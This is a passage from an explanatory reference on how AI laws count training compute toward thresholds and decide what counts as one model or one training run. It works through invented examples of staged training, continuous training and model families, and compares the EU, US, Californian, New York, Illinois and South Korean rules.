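# What counts as one model or one training run under AI compute thresholds

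## What a compute threshold counts and where "one model" becomes unclear

A compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations a model's training must exceed for an AI law, or a stricter part of one, to apply to the model. Under Article 51(2) of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and its provider has extra safety duties unless it can rebut the presumption. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier models, has a threshold of 10^26, and its count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

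Rules like these work only if someone can tell which operations belong to which model. This is easy when a developer trains a model once, from scratch, and releases it unchanged. But developers also resume old runs, train new models on text generated by older ones, average several sets of weights, and sell several versions under one name. In these cases, deciding which operations to count is harder than adding them up.

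### Operations, weights and runs

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed plan (the architecture) for combining those numbers with an input. Training usually begins with random weights. The computer takes a stretch of text split into word fragments, or tokens, and predicts each next token. It then compares each prediction with the real token and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this process many times with more text.

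Each addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which runs at up to 312 trillion FLOP per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, one chip would take roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, and about 53,000 chips would take a week.

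Nobody has to count the operations one by one. For the commonest design, a dense transformer (a network in which every parameter works on every token), Annex A.2 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter for each token to produce a prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to calculate the corrections. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would therefore take about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 60% of the EU threshold.

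A developer can also estimate compute from hardware use by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reached. In the Commission's example, a language model that took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, at an assumed 50% utilisation, used 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The Commission accepts either method and any estimate the provider believes is accurate to within 30%, but it wants the figure reported to two significant digits.

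Developers train models in stages. In pre-training, the large first stage, the model learns from a huge general body of text, which produces the base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or a second "reward" model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Throughout these stages, developers save checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights at a given moment. Anyone who has a checkpoint can start a new run from it. A training run is one continuous process of updating weights on data, but the laws use the phrase without defining where a run begins or ends.

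The later stages' share of total compute is uncertain. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimated that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. That estimate is now out of date, because developers have since built reasoning models that depend heavily on reinforcement learning. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek was the only maker of such models to have published details of how it divided its compute, so outsiders have to guess at the split for the others.

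### Why lawmakers count operations

Compute thresholds use training compute as a stand-in for capability. The case for this rests on scaling laws, the observation that a model's prediction error falls predictably as its training compute grows. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and greater capability tends to bring more ways to do harm. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, that a cloud company can check it without seeing trade secrets, and that it tracks cost, which mostly keeps small firms out of scope.

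Training compute is a crude measure of capability, as defenders of thresholds admit. Better algorithms get more out of the same operations every year. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute, at a small fraction of the cost. Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that thresholds might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler answer that a threshold should only be a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Erben and colleagues would use it more narrowly, to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and acknowledges that it must adjust the 10^25 figure when technology makes that necessary.

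Which compute should count toward a threshold depends partly on what the threshold is a proxy for. If it is a proxy for capability, all the compute that made the model more capable should count, whoever paid for it. If it is meant to identify well-funded developers, the compute behind weights that someone else released for free should probably be excluded. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) takes a position close to the second on free resources. It would exclude the compute behind openly available models and data, partly because that compute is poorly documented and partly because anyone can build on those resources. It suggests an exception for resources that the same developer released shortly before, since a company could otherwise publish its own half-finished model and restart its count from zero.

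Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the scaling laws describe pre-training, fine-tuning adds little compute, and re-measuring a model after every small adjustment is impractical. The first and third reasons still hold to some extent, but the second depends on the 2024 figures. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act instead includes "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" in the cumulative amount of training compute.

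### The total and the object

The phrase "a model trained with more than 10^25 operations" raises two questions. The first is which operations count toward the total for a given set of weights. The second is whether a developer with five related sets of weights has one regulated model or five.

People often confuse the question of which compute counts with the question of what counts as one model, because the answer to one can change the answer to the other. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a checkpoint, then uses 1 × 10^24 to train it into a chat version and 1.5 × 10^24 to train it into a version for programmers. If these count as two models, each including the checkpoint's compute, their totals are 9 × 10^24 and 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, both under the EU threshold of 10^25. If the same training runs all count toward one model, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold.

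The AI Act gives little help in deciding what counts as one model, because it does not define "AI model". Article 3(63) defines a "general-purpose AI model" as an "AI model" that displays significant generality, can do a wide range of tasks and can be integrated into many downstream systems. This definition covers which models are general-purpose, but not where one model stops and the next begins. In Section 2.2 of its guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that distillation, merging and similar techniques make it hard to draw that line, and it takes a broad approach, treating a provider's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle.

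Researchers have not settled what counts as one model. Heim and Koessler define a model as the weights and source code, and call everything around them the system. Casper and colleagues define a model as "a neural information processing structure trained using machine learning", which distinguishes it from a chat application but does not settle whether a model and a briefly fine-tuned version of it are one model or two. They acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that lawmakers might regulate developers or model families instead, but they leave the practical details to others. Erben and colleagues point to OpenAI's frequent updates as a case where it has become hard to tell new models from modified old ones.

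### A model's history as points and arrows

Total compute is easier to reason about with a diagram in which each training run is a point labeled with the compute it used. Two kinds of arrow connect the points. A weight arrow goes from one run to another that starts from weights the first produced. An output arrow goes from one run to another that trains on text or other data generated by the first run's model. Generating that data also takes compute, which should be recorded on the arrow because neither run's own figure includes it.

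Here is an invented history with four runs:

- Run A pre-trains the base model from random weights. This is the 100-billion-parameter model from above, at 6 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Run B takes A's last checkpoint and continues pre-training on newer text, at 2 × 10^24. A weight arrow joins A to B.
- Run C applies reinforcement learning to B's checkpoint, at 1 × 10^24, and the developer releases the result. A weight arrow joins B to C.
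- Run T, some months earlier, trained a much bigger model with a trillion parameters, at 3 × 10^25. That model, the teacher, then wrote a trillion tokens of text, and the developer put the best of them into B's training data without publishing any. An output arrow joins T to B. Writing takes only the prediction half of the work, about two operations per parameter per token, so the cost on the arrow is 2 × 10^24.

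The lineage of the released model is everything reached by following the arrows backwards from C. The possible counting rules differ in how far back to follow the arrows and which kinds to follow. This reference labels four of these rules with its own names, which do not appear in any statute or guideline.

| Reading | What goes into the total | The example | Over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-run | The final run only (C) | 1 × 10^24 | No |
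| Weight-lineage | Every run back along the weight arrows (A, B, C) | 9 × 10^24 | No |
| Commission | The weight lineage, plus the cost of generating non-public training data | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Full-lineage | The Commission reading, plus the training of any teacher (T) | 4.1 × 10^25 | Yes |

The highest total is 41 times the lowest. The 30% margin of error in the Commission's guidelines is small by comparison and matters only near the threshold, where it exceeds the difference between the second and third rows. None of the four totals reaches California's threshold of 10^26.

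The Commission reading follows Annex A.1 of the guidelines. Compute counts if it directly updated the model's weights, produced weights the model inherited, or generated private synthetic data, including samples the developer discarded. If the developer generated 100 samples and kept ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used to train teacher models or reward models doesn't count. Neither does compute that helps only by teaching people something, such as a failed experiment that shows engineers what to avoid. The picture has no arrow for this last kind of compute.

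This wide sum applies only to the 10^25 test. The guidelines also use a figure of 10^23 as an indication that a model is general-purpose, and for that test Annex A.1 counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. The example model therefore has two EU totals, 9 × 10^24 for the 10^23 test and 1.1 × 10^25 for the 10^25 test.

Casper and colleagues propose a wider count than the full-lineage reading. A developer would count all the technical compute it uses upstream of the final system, including abandoned branches, and exempt only open resources and work done purely to reduce risks to society. They worry that developers could game the rules by moving compute into any category the rules leave out.

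### Where the counting rules come from

The detail on all of this comes mostly from five documents, which carry very different weight.

The Commission's guidelines matter most because the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them, although they are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Since 2 August 2026 that enforcement has included fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The guidelines allow for revision as technology and case law develop, but the Commission does not seem to have revised them yet. In late August 2026 its page for the guidelines still offered the text of 18 July 2025.

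Erben and colleagues wrote their study as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, and it carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the Commission's position. They recommend counting by default everything that directly contributes to parameter updates, with exclusions based on clear criteria. They acknowledge that such advice dates quickly and say they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier.

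In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that large AI companies set up, published an issue brief on measuring training compute. Casper and colleagues say that the Forum represents industry interests and object that the brief's method leaves out the training of teacher models. But Heim and Koessler recommended following the brief.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier's paper appeared at a 2025 workshop on technical AI governance. They wrote it with no particular law in mind, and one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Their comparison with the EU uses the Commission's draft guidelines, which counted teacher models. The final guidelines do not, so their praise for the Commission on that point no longer applies.

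*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines how developers could evade a threshold through techniques such as fine-tuning, reusing existing models and enlarging them, which can raise capability while keeping total training compute low.

These five opinions are not independent. Lennart Heim co-wrote both the 2024 paper with Koessler and the study for the Joint Research Centre. Villalobos commented on that study, and Heim and Erben commented on the paper by Casper and colleagues. Where the researchers agree, their agreement is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests.

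## Resumed and staged training: when several runs add up to one total

Developers seldom train a large model in one unbroken stretch, because faults stop the job, newer text becomes available, and later stages may start months after pre-training ends. The point where each run stops affects the total if a law counts only the compute of a single run, but hardly matters if the law adds the runs together.

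### Where one run ends and the next begins

Suppose a developer starts pre-training on 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The European Commission's figures for that chip are a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, so the cluster performs about 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day. On day 40, after 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a fault stops the job. The engineers reload the last checkpoint, saved six hours earlier, and train for another 20 days on 30,000 chips, bringing the total to 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

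Most engineers would call that one run. Along with the weights, they normally save the state of the optimiser (the running averages that help set the size of each adjustment) and their place in the data, so the restarted job does nearly the same arithmetic as it would have without the fault. The change in the number of chips doesn't prevent a provider from calculating the total, because the provider can apply the Commission's hardware formula separately to each period with a constant number of chips and add up the results. The six lost hours used about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of one percent of the total, and contributed nothing to the final weights. The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded branches from its count, and the same logic would exclude those hours.

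Three months later the developer wants the model to know about recent events, so it loads the finished weights and trains them on newer text for eight more days, using 1 × 10^25 FLOP. The method is the same, but the data are new and the engineers have probably changed the learning rate (which controls the size of each update to the weights). People could call this either the end of pre-training or a new run, but the amount of compute is the same. It brings the pre-training total to 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

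The next stage is reinforcement learning on the 7 × 10^25 checkpoint, which uses another 4 × 10^25 operations. Both the data and the method change, and few engineers would call this the same run. Meanwhile, a second team fine-tunes a copy of the same checkpoint into a cheaper chat version, using 1 × 10^25 operations.

Whether each of these events starts a new run depends on the test:

| Event | Did the job stop? | Did the data change? | Did the method change? |
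|---|---|---|---|
| Restart after the fault | Yes | No | No |
| Continued pre-training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chat branch | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If every stop ends a run, the developer has made five runs, and the largest used 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If only a change of data ends a run, there are four, and the largest used 6 × 10^25. If only a change of method ends a run, there are three, and the largest used 7 × 10^25. No run passes 10^26 under any of these tests, even though producing the weights that came out of reinforcement learning took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in total. The first two tests are also easy to get around, since a developer can stop a job or change its mix of data whenever it likes.

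Adding up compute by weight lineage avoids this problem. Each branch inherits the whole trunk, so the trunk's 7 × 10^25 counts in full toward both. The reasoning version totals 1.1 × 10^26 and the chat version 8 × 10^25. Together that is 1.9 × 10^26, although the developer used only 1.2 × 10^26. This isn't double counting, because each total covers the history of one set of weights, and a threshold on models doesn't depend on the developer's overall compute. Two products from the same trunk can therefore fall on opposite sides of a threshold, at least if the law treats them as two models.

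### What counts inside a reinforcement learning stage

The figure of 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning depends on whether it counts the compute the model uses to write its attempts as well as the compute it uses to learn from them. By the rule of thumb for dense transformers, writing a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes about six. If the developer trains on every attempt, writing takes a quarter of the stage's compute. If the model writes ten attempts for each one the developer trains on, writing takes 20 operations per parameter for every six used for learning, or 77% of the stage's compute.

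In that second case, if a rule counted only the compute that directly updates the weights, the stage would come to about 9 × 10^24 and the reasoning version to 7.9 × 10^25, which is under the threshold. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data, which counts discarded samples, would seem to include the compute used to write the samples as well. California's phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning is probably broad enough to include it too, but the statute doesn't go into this detail.

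### From "any model" to "any training run": the US federal rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to report on "any model that was trained using a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 operations, until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. Because the order attached the threshold to the model, the natural way to apply it is to count all the computing used to train the finished weights, which gives 1.1 × 10^26 operations for the reasoning version. But the threshold did not mention fine-tuning or use a word such as "cumulative", and Pistillo and Villalobos concluded that it was unclear whether fine-tuning compute counted. A developer could have argued that it trained a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold, and adjusted it afterwards.

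In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that changed the unit from the model to the training run. Under the draft in the Federal Register (2024), companies would have had to notify the Department every quarter if they were conducting, or planned within six months to conduct, "any AI model training run using more than 10^26 computational operations". The draft defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power" and listed techniques from both pre-training and fine-tuning as examples of training.

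Reinforcement learning is clearly training under that definition, but it is unclear whether pre-training followed by reinforcement learning is one process or two. If it is two, the developer has conducted runs of 7 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 and has nothing to report. If "process" covers everything from random weights to release, the developer has conducted one run of 1.1 × 10^26 and must notify. The first reading fits ordinary usage better, and it would have made the draft rule narrower than the order behind it. The Department may have chosen the run as the unit because a company can forecast a run six months ahead, whereas a model's final total depends on decisions not yet made.

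Nobody had to resolve this, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Department had issued a final rule. A later federal executive order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models but gave no compute figure. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, it left that decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

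### "Cumulative" in the EU

The EU rule explicitly adds the stages together. Article 51(2) refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training, and recital 111 extends this to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The invented developer passes the EU's 10^25 threshold during pre-training, so its figures must be smaller to show the effect of adding stages. If they are divided by ten, pre-training uses 7 × 10^24 and reinforcement learning uses 4 × 10^24. Each stage is below the threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above it.

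The Commission's notification rules fit this case quite well. The Commission expects a provider to estimate the cumulative total before the large pre-training run starts. If the smaller developer plans only 7 × 10^24 at that point, it doesn't have to notify. It should still keep checking its actual and expected compute for as long as the model exists. If it later decides to add the reinforcement learning, it has two weeks to notify after it knows that the total will pass 10^25, which may be before the reinforcement learning starts.

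A provider can't lower a model's total compute by claiming that its lifecycle began with a later training run. The Commission treats the lifecycle as starting at the large pre-training run, but under Annex A.1 of the guidelines, the compute behind any existing weights that a model starts from also counts. For example, if a developer trains a first version with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and then trains the same weights on much more text with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, even if the developer claims that only the second run is the large one.

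Read literally, the words "prior to deployment" in recital 111 exclude any training after the first release, so a developer could launch early and do the rest of the training afterwards without it counting. The Commission, however, generally counts all compute that "contributed or will contribute" to the model's capabilities, whether the provider uses it before or after release. One way to reconcile the recital with this rule is to treat each updated version as having its own deployment, which comes after all the training behind it, but a court might not agree. Pistillo and Villalobos separately question whether "cumulative" covers all fine-tuning or only amounts above some level of relevance.

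### California and the states that copied it

By contrast, California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It would also have covered models made by fine-tuning one of those with at least 3 × 10^25 more operations, at a cost above $10 million. Pistillo and Villalobos read this to mean that fine-tuning counted only if the starting model was already over the threshold. A developer who started with a model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations and added 4 × 10^25 would not have been covered.

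SB 53, which replaced it in 2025, closes that gap. Its 10^26-operation threshold counts the compute for the first run and for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer later makes to an earlier model (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The statute names reinforcement learning, so the reasoning version totals 1.1 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model. It doesn't name continued pre-training, but it would be hard to argue that 1 × 10^25 FLOP of it is not a material modification.

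Under this wording, the boundary of a run matters much less, because compute on either side of it counts. The meaning of "material" is still unclear. The phrase "other material modifications" implies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are themselves material modifications, but a developer just above the threshold might argue that a very light fine-tune isn't one. SB 53 sets no percentage that would settle this dispute, which would matter only when the light fine-tune's compute could push the total over the threshold.

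The timing of a developer's plans matters more, because SB 53 applies to a person who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one, and who has used "or intends to use" enough compute. If the developer planned the reinforcement learning from the start, it was a frontier developer on the first day of pre-training, when it had used almost no compute. If it decided to add that stage later, it became one only then. Outsiders can't easily check intentions, and the legislature seems to have recognized the general problem. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year and consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

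New York and Illinois have since adopted nearly the same sentence. New York's S. 8828, which amended the RAISE Act, adds up the original run and the later stages as SB 53 does. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) concludes that training after the original run could take a model over the threshold. Governor Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the Act, so the department could clarify what "material" means.

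In Illinois, the engrossed version of SB 315 (the version that goes forward after a chamber's amendments) already contained the sentence. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Act's threshold in the same terms, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Act takes effect on the same day as New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The engrossed text differs slightly from California's law because its definition of a frontier developer covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, without California's words about intention. This made it less clear when a developer with a multi-stage plan would come under the law.

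### South Korea's decree

South Korea also uses the word "cumulative", but with less detail. Its AI Basic Act and enforcement decree have applied since 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* says that Article 23(1) of the draft decree imposes safety duties on AI systems whose "cumulative computation used for learning" is at least 10^26 FLOP and that meet criteria published by the science minister. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the same figure and also applies it to systems rather than models.

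The word "cumulative" suggests adding the stages together, and reinforcement learning is learning in the ordinary sense. But the draft article has no list like the one in recital 111, and the minister's criteria could narrow the article's scope. The ministry's draft guidelines address how to calculate the total. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* lists three ways to measure cumulative compute: theoretical estimation, empirical or statistical methods, and hardware logs. The choice of method doesn't determine which stages count, though a hardware log covering every stage would make them easy to add up.

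For the reasoning version, with its 7 × 10^25 of pre-training and 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the rules with a 10^26 threshold come out like this:

| Rule | Unit | Does it add the stages? | Is the model over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | Model | Unclear | Probably |
| Commerce Department draft, 2024 (never final) | Training run | Unclear | Probably not |
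| California SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | Model | Only if the starting model was already covered | No |
| California SB 53 | Model | Yes | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Model | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Model | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea, draft decree | System | Probably | Probably, subject to the minister's criteria |

The last-run reading would give only 4 × 10^25 for the same weights. Counting pre-training alone, as Heim and Koessler recommend, would give 7 × 10^25.

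### Fine-tuning instead of retraining

Pistillo and Villalobos show why a developer might want training stages counted separately. In their example, a developer owns Model A, which is below the threshold, and wants a more capable model. Training a new Model B from scratch would exceed the threshold and trigger reporting duties. The developer instead fine-tunes Model A on general-purpose data, using an amount of compute that is below the threshold by itself but brings the combined total above it. If the law ignores the earlier stage, or does not count fine-tuning as training, the developer gets a more capable model without the reporting duties.

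A developer training from scratch can use more compute for both more parameters and more text, while the owner of Model A can only add text because the number of parameters is already fixed. Model A with 4 × 10^25 operations of extra training will therefore usually be somewhat weaker than a well-designed model that used 1.1 × 10^26 from the beginning, though it could still be much stronger than the original Model A.

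Pistillo and Villalobos think counting all fine-tuning would go too far. They cite an estimate that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed more than a million of them, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama, and no regulator could follow them all. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the compute that originally trained the model, whether in a single round or several added together.

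They get the 15% from the scaling law in the Chinchilla paper, a 2022 study by DeepMind researchers:

1. In that law, a model's loss (its prediction error) falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15.
2. The loss figures in the paper vary by about 1% (one standard deviation), so to be 95% confident that a model has really improved, a developer needs to see the loss fall by about 2%.
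3. Multiplying compute by 0.98^(−1/0.15), which is 1.144, lowers the loss by 2%. That is 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15% to avoid false positives.

The rule about instalments is needed because, without it, five successive updates that each added 14% to the running total would nearly double the model's compute, and none of them would count.

The paper defends the line as fair, because equally capable models would be treated equally however developers made them. It also argues that the line is practical, since it identifies fewer than ten developers with models above 1.5 × 10^25 operations, and fine-tuning at the scale in question would cost over $15 million, too much for individuals and small labs.

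The exemption has very little effect on the total itself. Leaving out fine-tuning of up to 15% can change whether a model reaches 10^26 FLOP only if its original training used between 8.7 × 10^25 and 10^26, since anything smaller can't reach the threshold with so little added. That band is narrower than the 30% error that the Commission tolerates in a provider's estimate. The proposal's illustration is confusing because it puts models with 1.5 × 10^25 operations within the US threshold. That number is 15% of the threshold, and a model of that size would need another 8.5 × 10^25 of fine-tuning to reach it. The proposal mainly reduces paperwork, because nobody would have to log small fine-tunes. That isn't worth much to one developer adding up its own stages, since it already pays for the chips and knows what they were used for.

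The derivation also has a weak point, because the Chinchilla law describes pre-training in which the model grows along with its data. Fine-tuning doesn't enlarge the model, so 14.4% more compute would probably lower its general prediction error by less than 2%. For particular skills, though, the derivation can underestimate the gains from fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a case in which fine-tuning with 0.1% to 1% of pre-training compute drastically improved a language model's performance on later tasks, and their rule would not count that compute.

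Large-scale reinforcement learning creates a more serious problem. The 15% line was meant to separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining in disguise, and in 2024 it could, because the largest ordinary share Heim and Koessler knew of was about 14%. In the invented case, reinforcement learning uses 57% as much compute as pre-training, though the developer is hiding nothing and building a reasoning model in the usual way. If shares like that are common, nearly every such model is over 15%, so the line no longer identifies evasion and the proposal amounts to adding all the compute together. How common they are is uncertain because few developers publish how they divide their compute, and the ratio of 7 to 4 is an assumption chosen to show the effect.

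### Training that never stops

A developer could also do without separate stages and keep training one set of weights indefinitely, releasing a checkpoint from time to time. Suppose it pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, releases it, and then trains it on new data at a steady 5 × 10^23 a month, with a new release every quarter. The releases have these totals behind them:

| Release | Compute since the last release | Weight-lineage total |
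|---|---|---|
| Launch | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Month 3 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^24 |
| Month 6 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |
| Month 9 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 |

A rule based on the last run doesn't work here because no run ever finishes. The developer could call each quarter's work a run and report 1.5 × 10^24 indefinitely. Adding up compute by lineage needs no end point, because the developer only has to keep a running total and check it at each release. The model crosses the EU threshold after eight months, between two releases. The duty to notify the Commission can arise earlier, as soon as the developer can foresee the crossing. A developer that commits to this schedule at launch can work out the crossing date that day.

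A counter of this kind only goes up, so any lineage that is trained for long enough will cross any fixed threshold. Compute from years ago counts as much as last week's, even if later training has overwritten most of what the model learned from it. The developer can reset the counter by starting again from random weights. But under the Commission reading, if the old model generates private training text for the new one, the compute used to generate that text counts toward the new model's total.

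The Commission's view that later work belongs to the same model can also help a developer. Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, and the guidelines apply this extra time to the model's entire lifecycle. A company that kept training such a model through 2026 could therefore rely on the later date, which would not cover a new model trained from scratch.

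Once a continuously trained model has passed 10^26, its developer has to work out which checkpoints need a transparency report under California's SB 53. A frontier developer must publish one before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law sets no numerical threshold for "substantially", but it requires a large frontier developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is big enough. A developer with small, frequent releases might never have one that qualifies when compared with the release before, even if the model changes a great deal over a year. To prevent this, its framework would have to compare each checkpoint with the last one it reported on.

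## Families and versions: how many models the law sees

A continuously trained model produces its versions one after another. Many developers also sell several versions at once under one name. Besides the compute behind each set of weights, these developers need to know how many models the versions count as, because much of the paperwork, testing and notification in AI laws is due separately for each model.

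### What a family name can cover

A family name is a marketing decision, and the products that share one can have very different histories. Suppose an invented developer sells five products under the name Heron:

| Product | How the developer made it | Compute behind the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Heron Chat | A large pre-training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, then 1 × 10^24 of fine-tuning | 2.1 × 10^25 |
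| Heron Reason | The same pre-training run, then 5 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Heron Restricted | The weights of Heron Reason, without the filter that blocks requests for help with hacking; only vetted security firms can buy it | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Heron Medium | Its own pre-training run, from random weights | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Heron Small | Its own pre-training run, from random weights | 3 × 10^24 |

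Chat and Reason are two branches of one base model. Medium and Small have the same brand and perhaps much of the same training text, but they inherited no weights from the bigger model or from each other, so each has its own compute total. If the developer had trained Small on text generated by Reason, Small would be a distilled model, which raises separate questions. Reason and Restricted have the same weights but different software around them.

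Outsiders often can't tell which of these relationships holds between two products. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2026) calls the model "the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series", which could equally mean further training of the Gemini 3 Pro weights or a new pre-training run. Whether the two products count as one model or two under a law can depend on which it was.

### One model per large pre-training run

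The European Commission counts models by large pre-training run, because it treats everything the provider later does to a model as part of that model's lifecycle. Its guidelines define this run as the foundational training on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities. Small experimental runs may come before it, and fine-tuning may follow. Work that someone else does on the provider's behalf counts as the provider's own.

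On this reading, Heron is three models. Chat, Reason and Restricted together count as one model, and Medium and Small count as one each. Two of the three are above 10^25.

The rule has no upper limit on how much a provider may change its own model. A company could pre-train with 1 × 10^25 FLOP, use five times as much compute on reinforcement learning, and still have the same model. Another company that made the same change to the same weights would almost certainly count as the provider of a new model, because the Commission applies a different test to changes by other companies. Recital 97 of the AI Act says that models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", but the Commission's final guidelines use this sentence only when discussing changes by other companies.

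Two cases remain hard to classify. One is a second large run that starts from old weights. If the developer pre-trains Heron's base model on new text for another 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the new run is development downstream of the first, but its size and purpose also make it a foundational run. The total is 6 × 10^25 FLOP either way, but the classification determines whether the provider has one model or two, and so whether it needs new documentation and a new notice.

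The other awkward case is a checkpoint with two branches, such as the earlier chat and programming versions, which are each under 10^25 FLOP but total 1.05 × 10^25 together. The Commission treats the branches as one model and generally counts all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. Together, these positions put the model over the threshold, although no single set of weights was trained with that much compute.

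That result is hard to defend if compute is a proxy for capability, because the programming branch learned nothing from the chat branch. Taking the largest branch would make more sense. The guidelines don't specify which method to use. The gap between the two is about 10%, well within the 30% error the Commission tolerates, but it would be larger for a developer with twenty branches.

### The draft that allowed new models

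Three months earlier the Commission's approach was different. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened a consultation on 22 April 2025. The paper it circulated, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, distinguished between "distinct models" and "model versions". Another large pre-training run by the same company always produced a distinct model. So could a big enough modification, and there were two tests for this, one for each set of duties:

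- For the duties of all general-purpose providers, such as documentation, a provider's own modification produced a distinct model if it used more than a third of the compute that made a model general-purpose. The draft put that figure at 10^22 FLOP (the final guidelines raised it to 10^23), so the line was roughly 3 × 10^21.
- For the extra duties on models with systemic risk, the modification had to cause a significant change in that risk. The AI Office would presume such a change if the modification used more than a third of 10^25, or roughly 3 × 10^24.

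Anything smaller was a version of the same model.

Probably the draft's worst feature is that both thresholds were absolute amounts of compute. By the rule of thumb for dense transformers, 3 × 10^21 FLOP is enough to train a 100-billion-parameter model on about 5 billion tokens. If that model had been pre-trained on 10 trillion tokens, fine-tuning it on one two-thousandth as much text would have made it a distinct model. For a trillion-parameter model, 500 million tokens would have been enough. The systemic-risk threshold was also easier to cross when modifying bigger models. The modification had to use a third of the original training compute for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, but only about 3% for one trained with 10^26.

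Because the tests were separate, they could also give different results for the same model. Heron Chat's 1 × 10^24 of fine-tuning is about 300 times the lower line but less than a third of the upper one. The developer would therefore have had to document Chat as a separate model, but treat it as only a version when assessing systemic risk. Heron Reason, with 5 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning, would have been a separate model for both purposes.

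The AI Office warned that this part of the paper, and especially its focus on the large pre-training run, was "especially likely to change". In the text of 18 July the focus on pre-training survived and the provider's own one-third tests were gone. For a provider, the two texts compare like this:

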